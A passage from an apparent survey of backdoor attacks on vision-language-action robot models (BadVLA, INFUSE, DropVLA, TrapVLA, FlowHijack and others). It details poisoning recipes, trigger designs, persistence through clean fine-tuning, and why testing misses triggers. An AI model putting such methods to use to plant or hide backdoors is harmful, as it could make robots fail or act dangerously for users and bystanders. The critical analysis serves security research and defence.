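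An attack can also combine a backdoor in the model's weights with contaminated memory. *EvolvAttack* (2026) trains a vision-language agent to behave differently depending on whether its memory is empty, clean or contaminated. When the backdoor activates early on, the agent writes the attacker's content into memory. The backdoor becomes stable once the agent retrieves that content while the visual trigger is present. The model's weights do not change after deployment. Clearing the memory should interrupt the attack, but the trained weights could start it again the next time the trigger appears.

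## Motor-control models whose triggered features are pushed away from normal ones

The planners and navigation agents in the previous experiments learned to do something specific when the trigger appeared, such as fetching a knife or stopping. An attacker who only wants a robot to fail doesn't need to teach it a specific action. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presented an attack of the same name that makes a VLA's features for triggered scenes so unlike those for normal scenes that the rest of the model can't turn them into useful movements.

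The attacker is a company that trains a VLA for a customer. It starts from a published model, can change the training data and the losses, and hands over the finished weights. It cannot influence how the customer deploys the robot.

### Separating the features

*BadVLA* divides a VLA into a perception module that turns images into features, a backbone that is mostly the language model, and an action module. The first stage of the attack trains only the perception module. In OpenVLA, the attackers changed only the small projector between the visual encoder and the language model.

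As before, f and g are the original and altered modules, and x and x\* are a clean input and its triggered copy. The loss is

stage-one loss = average of ‖g(x) − f(x)‖² − α · average of ‖g(x\*) − g(x)‖²

The first term, like the Consistency Loss in the yoga-ball attack, keeps clean features close to their original values. The second term is the squared distance between a triggered feature and its clean counterpart. It has a minus sign, so training the module increases this distance. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

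Suppose a clean feature stays at (2, 1). Triggered features at (5, 1), (2, 4) and (−1, 1) are all 3 away from it, so each contributes −9α to the loss. Moving a triggered feature farther from the clean one lowers the loss, whatever the direction. The Anchor Loss, by contrast, moved triggered features towards one point, the feature of the word "Stop".

Before stage one, the features of clean and triggered inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the perception module hardly responded to the trigger. Afterwards the similarity was 0.21, an angle of about 78 degrees. This measurement is useful because the loss doesn't guarantee a change of direction, since the module could also have increased the distance by making triggered features longer.

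### Leaving the rest of the model unprepared

Stage two freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and action module on clean demonstrations, with the ordinary imitation loss:

stage-two loss = −average of log π(a | x), over clean demonstrations only

The loss contains no triggered inputs and no target action. The policy learns to act on clean features but gets no training on the region where the triggered ones now lie.

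A model with a single number z as its feature shows why this makes the robot unreliable there. Suppose clean scenes have z = 1 or z = 2, and the correct sideways movements are 2 mm and 4 mm. Two different policies fit these demonstrations perfectly:

| Policy | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 10 (triggered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2z | 2 mm | 4 mm | 20 mm |
| −z² + 5z − 2 | 2 mm | 4 mm | −52 mm |

Both policies have zero error on clean data, but they move the hand in opposite directions when the trigger is present. Which one training finds depends on the starting weights and other details unrelated to what the attacker wants. The trained model may still fail consistently, for example by always drifting left. The attacker could discover this by watching the model, but can't choose it through either objective.

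The recorded paths of the robot's hand fit this account. With the trigger present, the hand started normally, then gradually left its usual path and missed the object. Each wrong command changes what the camera sees next, so small errors accumulate.

The paper is inconsistent about how much control the attack gives. Its listed contributions include a "targeted attack design" and "precise control", and its general formula contains a malicious action, but neither of the losses above uses that action. The conclusion describes the attack as untargeted, and the limitations leave targeted attacks to future work.

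### Results on LIBERO

Most of the tests use the LIBERO benchmark, which has 130 tasks with written instructions, such as "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket." Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where objects are, Object varies which objects the robot handles, and Goal varies what the robot has to achieve. The fourth, called Long or LIBERO-10, contains longer sequences and comes from a group of 100 tasks. Researchers often use the other 90 for training.

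Zhou, Tie and colleagues attacked four versions of OpenVLA, one for each suite, with three triggers: a block of pixels added to the image, a red mug and a red stick. These are the averages over the four suites.

| Trigger | Clean success, ordinary model | Clean success, backdoored model | Success with trigger, backdoored model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
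| Red mug | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.3% | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.0% | 1.3% | 96.1% |

The ordinary model still completed at least 95% of tasks on average with a trigger in view, so distraction doesn't explain the failures. Nearly all the underlying percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 trials per suite. A difference of 1.7 points would then amount to a single trial, and the small losses in clean success could easily be due to chance.

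The researchers also attacked SpatialVLA on three tasks in SimplerEnv, another simulator. The backdoored model completed none of them with the trigger present. Without the trigger, it succeeded 70% of the time on each task, compared with 80%, 70% and 70% for the ordinary model. These figures are all multiples of ten, so the researchers may have run very few trials.

The results of removing parts of the training are for the pixel block and are measured against a slightly different baseline from the one above.

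| Training | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| Without the separation term | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| Without the reference term | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Without stage two | 0% | 0% |

The last row is surprising because the reference term is supposed to keep clean features in place. Evidently the features moved far enough to make the original policy useless, and stage two had to teach the policy to use the new ones. A customer who received only the altered perception module and attached an existing policy to it would immediately notice the failure.

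#### Size, position and objects

The researchers tested trigger patches that covered 1%, 5% and 10% of the image. Even the smallest disrupted the robot, though its attack success was somewhat lower than that of the larger ones. Moving the patch between the centre, the top left and the bottom right made almost no difference, so the perception module had learned to respond to the patch's appearance rather than to one location.

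The mug and the stick had similar effects, though objects are a harder test because their appearance changes with the viewing angle. The paper calls these triggers physical, but the experiments took place in simulation. It reports no tests with other mugs or other red objects, so it's unclear how often an ordinary kitchen would set off the backdoor by accident.

### A success rate that counts failures

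BadVLA's attack success rate combines the damage done by the trigger with the model's performance on clean tasks:

attack success = (1 − T/T₀) × (C/C₀), with a maximum of 100%

T is the backdoored model's task success rate with the trigger, and C is its rate without it. T₀ and C₀ are the same rates for an ordinary model. On the Long suite, with the red stick as the trigger, the ordinary model completed 96.7% of tasks whether or not the stick was present. The backdoored model completed 5.0% with the stick and 93.3% without it. Attack success is therefore (1 − 5.0/96.7) × (93.3/96.7), or 91.5%.

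The formula improves on counting failures. It doesn't credit the attack with tasks that an ordinary model also fails when the object is in view, and it gives a low score to an attack that ruins the model altogether. But it only measures whether the robot completed the user's task, so models A and B in the earlier cup example both score 91.9%, although only model B reliably put the cup in the bin.

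Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured separately how often a triggered robot failed its original task and how often it completed the attacker's task, which was to ignore the instruction and put a different object on a plate. With GoBA, an earlier targeted attack, the robot failed its original task in 94.2% of triggered runs on the Goal suite but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. In this case, most of the runs that a failure count would call successful did not achieve the attacker's goal.

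They also retested BadVLA on four models. Triggered robots failed their tasks in 91.2% of runs on OpenVLA, 75.9% on OpenVLA-OFT, 72.4% on π0 and 66.7% on π0.5. An ordinary OpenVLA already failed 32.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% to 8.7% for the others, so its higher figure is not directly comparable with theirs. BadVLA still clearly disrupted all four models, though less completely than in the original experiments.

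### When clean and poisoned gradients conflict

BadVLA trains the model to respond to the trigger in one stage and to perform normally without it in another. Label poisoning usually trains one set of weights for both goals at once, using clean and poisoned demonstrations. In *BadVLA*'s experiments, two such attacks left the robot unable to complete any task, with or without a trigger, possibly because the gradients for the two goals conflicted.

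The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights increases that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Take a model with two weights. Suppose the clean examples call for the step (1, 0) and the poisoned ones for (−0.6, 0.8). Both steps have a length of 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.6, so they partly oppose each other. If 5% of the data is poisoned, the combined step is

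0.95 × (1, 0) + 0.05 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.92, 0.04)

The combined step (0.92, 0.04) has a component of 0.92 along the clean direction and 0.92 × (−0.6) + 0.04 × 0.8 = −0.52 along the poisoned direction, so the model gets better at its ordinary tasks and worse at the backdoor. If the poisoned step were (0, 1) instead, at right angles to the clean step, the combined step would be (0.95, 0.05) and the model would improve at both.

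Joint training can still work, because the clean gradient shrinks as the model learns its ordinary tasks. If the clean step falls to (0.05, 0) while the poisoned one stays the same, the combined step is (0.0175, 0.04), and its component along the poisoned direction is now positive, at about 0.02. If joint training settles before either loss reaches its own minimum, the two weighted gradients must cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions. A negative similarity is therefore normal even in a successful run.

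#### What ATAAT measured

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, call this conflict gradient interference and consider it the basic reason older backdoor methods fail on VLAs. They tracked the similarity between the two gradients while fine-tuning OpenVLA on LIBERO. It settled at about −0.4 for a version of BadVLA adapted to joint training and stayed near zero for their own attack, ATAAT, which they designed to keep the gradients at right angles.

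On the Spatial suite, with 5% of the data poisoned, the model backdoored with ATAAT completed 88.8% of clean tasks and reached the attacker's target in 83.5% of triggered trials. The corresponding rates were 17.5% and 13.1% for the adapted BadVLA, and 4.5% and 0.8% for a simple patch attack in the style of BadNets.

Interference can explain why a backdoor fails to form, but it doesn't explain the collapse in ordinary performance well. If clean gradients overwhelm the poisoned ones, as Chen and colleagues argue, the model should ignore the trigger and still learn its clean tasks. This happened in one of their own experiments, where they reduced their attack to a visible trigger with false labels. Target success fell to 3.2%, but clean success was 88.1%. The patch attack is very similar, yet its clean success was 4.5%. The two tests used different suites, but the 88.1% came from the Long suite,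 which is normally the hardest. Something other than interference, perhaps the way the researchers set up the comparison attacks, probably caused much of the collapse.

#### Conflict with one poisoned demonstration in a hundred

Huang and colleagues studied gradient conflict in OpenVLA-OFT at a poisoning rate of 1%. In ordinary joint training, the clean and poisoned gradients conflicted in 68.14% of their measurements, with an average similarity of −0.103. Their method uses clean and poisoned examples to update separate sets of added weights, then merges the sets at the end. It reduced conflicts to 38.03% of measurements and raised the average similarity to +0.091.

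They also changed the trigger object's appearance, size and placement to strengthen its effect on the model. Testing the two measures separately on the Spatial suite shows more clearly how much the conflict matters.

| Trigger object | Training | Clean success | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Separate updates | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Optimised | Ordinary joint training | 89.2% | 68.8% |
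| Optimised | Separate updates | 95.2% | 86.4% |

Joint training planted a working backdoor despite frequent conflicts. Separating the updates added 17.6 points, while optimising the trigger added 66. This agrees with the earlier 20/80 calculation, in which an attacker with little poisoned data needed a trigger that the model represented very distinctly. The conflict seems to hinder the attacker, but it seems far from the complete barrier described in *ATAAT*.

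The full method completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered runs, averaged over four models and the four LIBERO suites, compared with 15.5% for the better of two earlier targeted attacks. The earlier attacks nearly always sent the hand towards the right object. They failed later, while lifting, carrying or placing it, because a few poisoned demonstrations had taught the model to reach for the object but not to complete the task. On a physical arm, with two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials and failed the user's task in 72.

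### Whether clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor

Most people who download a VLA fine-tune it on demonstrations from their own robot. These demonstrations normally contain no triggers, so the training loss does not directly penalise the backdoor.

In a very simple model, the backdoor would survive training on clean data. Suppose the output is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where z₁ describes the task and z₂ is zero unless the trigger is present. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for w₂ is twice the error times z₂. This is always zero on clean data, so w₂ keeps its value however long the user trains. In a real model, the same weights process scenes with and without the trigger, so clean training also changes the response to the trigger. The size of that change depends partly on which weights the training updates.

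Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured how much each part of OpenVLA-OFT changed when fine-tuned on several sets of clean demonstrations. The visual encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the component that reads the robot's own joint positions. A plausible reason is that a new robot or task requires new movements but doesn't change what objects such as cups look like.

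Their attack, INFUSE, plants the backdoor only in the parts that barely change during fine-tuning and freezes the others. The attacker publishes the poisoned base model and has no further access. The researchers planted the backdoor using 90 tasks outside the four LIBERO suites, then simulated the victim by fine-tuning the model on clean demonstrations from those suites. The table gives averages after that fine-tuning.

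| Attack on OpenVLA | Clean success | Success with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 95.4% | not applicable |
| BadNet, fixed patch with false labels | 92.9% | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial-VLA, outputs pushed far from the right ones | 93.3% | 68.5% | 27.4% |
| BadVLA | 87.1% | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| INFUSE | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |

Zhou, Wei and colleagues show the rates before fine-tuning only in a chart, where the three other attacks start much higher and drop sharply while INFUSE stays high throughout. INFUSE also remained effective after fine-tuning on π0.5, with an attack success rate of 85.9% compared with 45.2% for BadVLA, and on SpatialVLA, where the rates were 91.7% and 39.4%. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also describe INFUSE as persisting through clean adaptation and use it, along with BadVLA, to test a defence.

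INFUSE's attack success rates use BadVLA's formula. Although INFUSE trains on demonstrations of the attacker's chosen movements, the results count only failures of the user's task. The formula also makes the attack's effect look larger than it was in tests on a physical Franka arm, because an ordinary model completed only 29.3% of the three physical tasks on average. For putting an object into a box, the attack success rate of 88.9% represents a drop in task completion from 18% to 2%.

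#### Location is only part of the explanation

Planting the same backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA gives the best evidence that location matters. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 95.3% when the backdoor was in the parts that fine-tuning barely changes, 42.2% when it was trained into the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the parts that fine-tuning changes most. The 42.2% result suggests that a backdoor trained into the whole model comes to depend on some parts that the victim later overwrites.

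But on OpenVLA, BadVLA also alters a component that fine-tuning barely changes, the projector, and it still lost most of its effect. The difference may come from what the attacks teach the model. INFUSE trains it to produce particular movements when the trigger appears. BadVLA relies on the policy having no useful response to the displaced features, and further training could accidentally teach it one.

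BadVLA's own fine-tuning test had a very different result. Zhou, Tie and colleagues planted the backdoor in a model for one suite and then fine-tuned it on clean data from another. Attack success was between 71.2% and 100% in all twelve combinations. The lowest figure reflects a drop in clean success rather than a weaker backdoor. Clean success in that case was only 70.0%, compared with 98.3% for the ordinary model, and 70.0/98.3 is 71.2%, so the robot must have failed practically every triggered trial.

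The two studies may have simulated victims who fine-tune differently. Zhou, Wei and colleagues criticise BadVLA for assuming that the attacker can influence the later fine-tuning. BadVLA freezes the perception module in stage two, but the paper doesn't state whether the module stayed frozen in the fine-tuning test. If it did, the displaced features would have survived intact. A user who fine-tunes every part of a model could therefore remove the backdoor much more effectively than one who freezes the perception module to save computing power.

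Clean fine-tuning only partly removed the backdoor planted by Huang and colleagues. The robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered runs before fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Success without the trigger also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so some of the decline may be because the robot became worse at tasks in general. Chen and colleagues argue that one version of their ATAAT attack should survive fine-tuning because it uses weights that ordinary tasks rarely activate, but they report no fine-tuning test. In the planner experiments by Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, a small amount of harmless fine-tuning reduced attack success to zero.

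## Forcing a chosen motor action, object or trajectory

BadVLA makes a robot fail but doesn't let the attacker choose what it does instead. Other attacks on VLAs train the robot to produce a specific behavior when the trigger appears, from opening its gripper at a certain moment to carrying out a whole task the user never asked for.

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, illustrates three attacks on the same LIBERO task, in which the robot must put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA's trigger in view, the arm moves away from the objects. Under DropVLA, it approaches an object as usual, but the gripper opens and interrupts the task. Under GoBA, the robot grasps and carries a "toxic box" instead of the groceries.

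### Opening the gripper

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), first released as TabVLA, targets a single command that opens the gripper. The attacker can only add poisoned demonstrations to the victim's fine-tuning data.

To make each poisoned demonstration, the attacker takes an ordinary one in which the robot picks up an object and carries it to its place. At a step where the gripper is holding the object, the attacker adds the trigger and changes the gripper label from +1 (closed) to −1 (open). The six numbers for the hand's movement stay the same, so the model learns to keep moving the hand as the task requires but release the object when the trigger appears.

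The attacker relabels eight steps in a row because the model, fine-tuned in the same way as OpenVLA-OFT, predicts eight commands at once and trains on overlapping eight-step stretches. Suppose the trigger appears at step 100 and the attacker relabels only that step. The stretch starting at step 100 has one "open" label followed by seven "closed" ones, while the stretch starting at step 101 has only "closed" labels. The two stretches have the same trigger and almost the same image, but their labels give opposite first commands. If the attacker relabels steps 100 to 107, the first stretch has eight "open" labels and the second has seven, so similar images get similar labels.

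In the tests, the simulator switched the trigger on once the robot had lifted the object past a set height. The attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds (25 steps of a 500 Hz control loop). The trigger was a red dot in the top left corner of the image, the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction, or both. These are average attack success rates over three training runs on LIBERO's Spatial suite.

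| Demonstrations poisoned | Red dot | "Carefully" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% | 98.2% |

The training set had 432 demonstrations, so the lowest poisoning rate corresponds to one or two poisoned demonstrations. Without the trigger, models with the red-dot backdoor kept about 99% of a clean model's success rate.

Results for the word differed sharply between training runs, which the averages don't show. At 1.25%, the average and its standard deviation of 57.3 points are consistent with two runs near 100% and one near zero. At 0.31%, they are consistent with one run above 90% and two near zero. With so few examples, the model apparently learned the word almost completely or not at all, depending on the random seed.

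A model trained with both triggers relied on the dot. Removing the word made no difference, while removing the dot lowered attack success to 1%. Changing the dot's shape, size or transparency had little effect, but when Xu and colleagues moved it to the centre of the image, attack success fell to 0.5% for the model trained on the dot alone and to 31% for the one trained on both triggers. BadVLA's patch worked almost equally well wherever it was placed.

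The backdoor also worked on LIBERO's Goal suite, which the models had not trained on. The dot opened the gripper in 96.3% of the runs in which the robot lifted an object, while the word did so in 0.7%.

#### How fast the gripper reacts

On average, the gripper opened 7 to 9 milliseconds after the dot appeared. This is simulated time and excludes the time the model needs to compute its answer, so a physical robot would react more slowly.

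The delay may also be little more than the wait for a new image. OpenVLA-OFT processes a new frame only after every eighth command, so a trigger that appears at a random point in a chunk has no effect for an average of 3.5 steps, which is exactly 7 milliseconds at 500 steps a second.

On a physical Franka arm running π0-FAST, the attack succeeded in only 20% of 200 trials, with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. The trigger was a blue cube in a fixed place on the table. Xu and colleagues attribute the low rate to the cube's position shifting in the camera image as the robot moves. This is consistent with the simulated results, in which moving the dot defeated the backdoor.

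### Sending the robot to another object

GoBA changes the goal of the whole task. The survey by Li and colleagues describes training data that links an ordinary physical object to movements towards a malicious goal. Once a victim has trained on this data, the attacker only needs to get the object into the camera's view. In the grocery example, the robot handles the toxic box competently, and a bystander who didn't know the instruction might not notice anything wrong.

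GoBA grades each triggered run according to whether the robot makes no attempt at the attacker's goal, tries and fails, or succeeds. The middle grade matters because a robot can abandon the user's task without finishing the attacker's.

### Carrying out a whole sequence

In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues use the poisoned demonstrations described earlier for an attack called BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot carry out a long sequence of movements. In simulation, they pick the sequence at random from the benchmark dataset, and the trigger is a popcorn container on the table together with the word "magic" in the instruction. They count an attack as successful only if the robot reproduces the chosen sequence.

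With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, the targeted success rates in simulation were as follows.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 19.2% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 87.8% | 53.3% | 44.4% | 21.0% | 51.6% |
| π0-FAST | 56.7% | 82.2% | 10.0% | 44.0% | 48.2% |

The headline result of 58.4% is the average over the three models. The paper gives inconsistent averages for π0-FAST. The average is about 43% in the introduction and in the comparison of poisoning rates, which would lower the overall average to just under 57%.

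Li and colleagues attribute the low rates on LIBERO-10 to its varied tasks and few demonstrations, and they note that the attack can't exceed the model's own abilities. That limit explains SpatialVLA's result well, since it completed only 19% of LIBERO-10 tasks without a trigger. The other weak results more likely come from a problem with the backdoor, because those models could do such tasks. OpenVLA completed 76.6% of ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks but only 19.2% of the attacker's sequences, and π0-FAST completed 74% of ordinary Goal tasks but only 10% of the attacker's.

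Poisoning more of the data did not reliably increase success. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoned share from 4% to 10%, average success went from 75.4% to 75.7% on OpenVLA, from 51.6% to 62.7% on SpatialVLA, and from 43.2% to 41.4% on π0-FAST.

The word alone worked better than the container alone, with average success rates of 66.7% and 46.2%. On OpenVLA's Goal tasks, the rates were 100% for the word and 5.3% for the container. DropVLA's finding looks like the reverse, although its word also reached 100% when 5% of the data was poisoned and became unreliable only at lower rates. The visual triggers also differ, since DropVLA's dot stays in one corner of the image, whereas a container on a table can look different from run to run.

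#### The Franka arm

For the physical tests, Li and colleagues trained two π0-FAST models to respond to a blue cube together with the word "magic". One was trained to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and the other to put it on a plate. On average, the robot carried out the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials with the trigger, and it completed 60% of its tasks without the trigger.

The comparable simulation figure is π0-FAST's 48.2%, because the 58.4% includes two models that were never run on the arm. By that comparison, the attack was no less effective on a physical robot, although the tasks were different and there were only two target sequences.

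### Choosing how the robot fails

*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) lets the attacker choose which mistake the robot makes: closing its gripper too early, grasping beside the object, releasing the object too early, or releasing it beside its destination. Each mistake has its own trigger, an innocuous phrase at the start of the instruction such as "Based on the task description," and a single model learns all four. To an onlooker, each mistake resembles one the robot might make without an attack.

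The attacker makes a poisoned demonstration by taking a successful one and changing only the steps where the mistake should occur, which in one example are 23 steps near the middle. The trigger phrase is in the instruction from the first step, but most steps keep their normal labels, so a model that ignores the phrase still fits most of the poisoned data.

TrapVLA counters this by comparing what the model does with and without the phrase at the same point in the task:

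predicted change = action with the phrase − action without it

During the mistake, an additional loss pushes the difference between the model's predicted actions with and without the phrase towards the difference between the two demonstrations. If the normal gripper label is +1 and the poisoned one is −1, the required change is −2, and a model that ignores the phrase has an error of 2 at that step. During the rest of the task, the loss penalises all but very small changes. Zhan and colleagues trained their planners on paired images for a similar purpose.

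#### Scoring the place of the mistake

Liu and colleagues record the hand's position when the gripper first closes or opens, depending on the mistake, and compare it with the position the attacker specified. They add up the errors in the three directions and count the attack as successful if the total is below 0.03, presumably in metres.

Suppose the attacker wants the gripper to close 50 mm to the left of a bottle. If it closes 60 mm to the left and 10 mm too far forward, the total error is 20 mm and the attack succeeds. If it closes 50 mm to the left but 20 mm too high and 20 mm too far forward, the total error is 40 mm and the attack fails, even though the robot still misses the bottle.

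The following averages over the four LIBERO suites are for OpenVLA-OFT. A model without a backdoor completed 97.1% of the clean tasks.

| Training | Clean success | Closes early | Grasps beside | Opens early | Releases beside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label poisoning with phrases | 91.5% | 6.0% | 82.0% | 0.6% | 84.2% |
| DropVLA, adapted by Liu and colleagues | 91.6% | 42.4% | 83.4% | 7.3% | 70.2% |
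| TrapVLA | 95.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 95.0% |

Ordinary label poisoning could move the place of a grasp or release but rarely changed the moment at which the gripper closed or opened.

On π0.5, though, ordinary label poisoning succeeded 92% to 98% of the time for each mistake, and TrapVLA did no better overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that π0.5's separate action component makes it easier to associate different phrases with different movements. TrapVLA may therefore solve a problem that only certain designs have.

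Whether an attack succeeds may also depend partly on chance. When Liu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data in ordinary training on OpenVLA-OFT, the attack's success rate at making the gripper close early rose from 68.6% to 82.4%, dropped to 10.2%, then rose again to 86.8% and 93.2%. They take this as evidence that the amount of poisoned data isn't decisive. But they list only one random seed, and DropVLA's word trigger succeeded or failed almost completely depending on the seed.

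Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 on a physical six-joint arm with an eggplant and a cup, running 30 trials for each combination of object and mistake. The robot made the specified mistake in 93% to 100% of trials, compared with 0% to 43% for the adapted DropVLA.

### Models with continuous motion

An attacker can replace one token with another in a model that uses action tokens, but a flow-matching model such as π0 has none. It learns the direction in which to move random starting numbers at each refinement step. If ε is the random start and A is the demonstrated movement, the correct direction is A − ε.

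Suppose the action is a single number, the random start is 0.2 and the demonstrated value is 1.0. The correct direction is +0.8, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. An attacker who wants −1.0 instead can train the model to predict a direction of −1.2 whenever the trigger is present.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks π0 by altering only the early part of the action refinement, which sets the general course of the movement. The later part fills in the details. The paper tests two kinds of target, a fixed pose for the arm and a small constant offset from the correct movement that makes the hand miss its object.

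Their triggers include an object in a particular state, such as an upside-down cup, and an ordinary item in the background. With the upside-down cup, the robot failed between 57.8% and 100% of its tasks, depending on the suite and the kind of target. On the Goal suite, it failed only about 10% of the time when the same cup was upright or on its side, so the model had learned to respond to the cup's orientation.

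Both targets prescribe a movement, but An and colleagues measure only how often the robot fails its task, so a robot that freezes in the chosen pose gets the same score as one that knocks over the cup. They also tested the attack on a Franka arm, but they describe individual failures and don't give success rates.

*SilentDrift* (2026) exploits action chunks. In their comparison of attacks, Xu and colleagues describe it as a drift that accumulates within chunks while the hand approaches an object. Errors can add up because many robots receive each command as a change in position. If each of eight commands in a chunk is 1 mm off to the left, the hand is 8 mm off before the model processes another image. After five chunks it could be 40 mm off, enough to miss a cup, although no single command looks unusual.

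The paper reports high attack success and nearly normal performance without the trigger. The attack was somewhat weaker on the Goal suite, probably because varied movements gave the robot more chances to recover.

### A trigger in the arm's starting pose

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a set of joint angles from which the arm starts its task as the trigger, instead of something in the camera image or the instruction. They imagine a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm and leaves it in that pose.

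The attacker reverses the sign of every action in the poisoned demonstrations, so that a joint movement of +2 degrees becomes −2. Because this rule is the same for every demonstration, it is easier to learn than random actions. Training the SmolVLA model on reversed actions made the robot fail in 89% to 92% of triggered runs, compared with 68% to 76% for random actions. Random actions also harmed performance more when the trigger was absent.

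Guo and colleagues tested five models on five tasks with an SO-101, a low-cost arm with six joints. Their attack had success rates of 89.5% to 98.3%, compared with 54.4% to 76.2% for BadVLA. In LIBERO, using the starting pose as the trigger had no consistent advantage over visual triggers. This difference supports their explanation that changes in lighting and viewpoint weaken visual triggers on physical robots but don't affect joint angles.

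The researchers call the attack untargeted and measure its success by counting failed tasks, although the labels prescribe an exact movement. Some of the LIBERO figures don't fit this measure. On the Long suite, the backdoored ACT model completed 48.3% of its tasks without the trigger and so failed 51.7%, but the reported attack success with the trigger is only 45.7%. Either the trigger made the robot slightly more successful at its tasks, or the researchers left out failures that would have happened anyway.

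Guo and colleagues suggest that a dataset's owner could plant such a backdoor as a watermark, to find out later whether someone had trained a model on the data. In a second experiment, which comes closer to measuring control, they put trained models into a range of candidate poses and measured how closely each response matched the planted behaviour. The correct pose gave the closest match in 97.3% of cases.

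### One rollout under five scores

Suppose the attacker wants the grocery robot to put the toxic box in the basket, and the trigger is present from the start. The robot picks up the box, carries it towards the basket and drops it 20 cm short, leaving the soup and the sauce on the table. This hypothetical rollout would get different scores under the metrics used for the attacks above.

| Score | What counts as success | Result |
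|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, as in *FlowHijack* | The user's task fails | Success |
| Graded, as in GoBA | The robot reaches the attacker's goal | Tried but failed |
| Whole sequence, as in BackdoorVLA | The robot reproduces the chosen sequence | Failure |
| Timed action, as in DropVLA | The gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of the trigger | Failure |
| Chosen mistake, as in TrapVLA, with a release planned 5 cm short | The gripper first opens within 3 cm of the planned point | Failure |

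If DropVLA's trigger appears while the soup is above the basket, the gripper opens and the soup falls in. The robot may then fetch the sauce and complete the user's task. This is a successful attack by DropVLA's score but a failed one by the untargeted score. TrapVLA's score doesn't depend on whether the robot completes the user's task either, so the attack still counts as a success if the robot closes its gripper early, opens it again and then grasps the object properly.

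### Which comparisons are valid

The main results table in *AttackVLA* uses a different score for each of three attacks. On OpenVLA, BadVLA makes the robot fail an average of at least 98% of tasks, TabVLA keeps the arm still throughout an average of at least 94.5% of trials, and BackdoorVLA makes the robot carry out the chosen sequence in an average of 75.4% of trials. Because the scores measure different things, the lower figure doesn't mean BackdoorVLA is the weaker attack. The results for the word and the popcorn container can be compared, because the attack, the models and the score are the same.

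*TabVLA*'s figures also can't confirm those in *DropVLA*, where success means that the gripper opens while the arm keeps moving. The two papers' results on the Franka arm probably come from the same trials, since both report 20% over 200 trials with the same model, trigger and tasks, and the papers share most of their authors.

BackdoorVLA's 50% on the same arm may be higher than that 20% because its trigger also included a word. The word doesn't shift when the camera moves, and in simulation it was the stronger part of the trigger. The difference therefore doesn't show that a whole sequence is easier to plant than one gripper command.

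DropVLA's success rate at opening the gripper is almost 100% in its own paper and 7.3% in TrapVLA's tests. The two figures can both be right because the tests differ. In the original experiments, the simulator switched the trigger on at the chosen moment, and the gripper could open anywhere. In TrapVLA's tests, the trigger phrase is present from the start, the gripper has to open at a specified place, and the model also learns three other mistakes. The comparison shows that DropVLA's method doesn't provide this control over where the gripper opens, but it is little evidence of how well the original attack does what its designers intended.

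*FlowHijack* and *State Backdoor* each compare their attack with an adapted version of BadVLA on the same models and tasks. With an upside-down cup as the trigger, for example, An and colleagues' version of BadVLA made π0 fail in 11.2% of the Goal tasks, against 100% for FlowHijack. The comparisons are reasonable if the adapted BadVLA was tested fairly, but they measure only failure rates, so they can't show that one attack controls the robot more precisely than the other.

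Equal poisoning rates can represent different amounts of poisoned data. Xu and colleagues count poisoned demonstrations, and estimate that the share of individual steps poisoned is only about half as large. Their attack success rate also excludes runs in which the robot never lifts the object, because the trigger then never appears. An attacker who needs the robot to lift the object would therefore succeed less often than the published rate suggests, particularly if the robot often fails to pick things up.

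## Protection during training and before deployment

Someone who downloads a robot model usually tests it on the tasks it is meant to do. Suppose the trigger is an object that appears in 0.1% of the test scenes. The chance that 500 rollouts all miss it is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so about six in ten such tests would never show the model its trigger. By the standards of this research, 500 rollouts is a large test. Huang and colleagues ran that many trigger-free rollouts for each model and task suite. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once would need about 3,000.

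The real chances of finding the trigger are often lower than the formula suggests, because it treats every rollout as a new scene. Huang and colleagues' 500 rollouts repeat ten tasks 50 times each, and a repeated task adds few new objects. If the benchmark doesn't contain the trigger object, testers won't find it however many rollouts they run.

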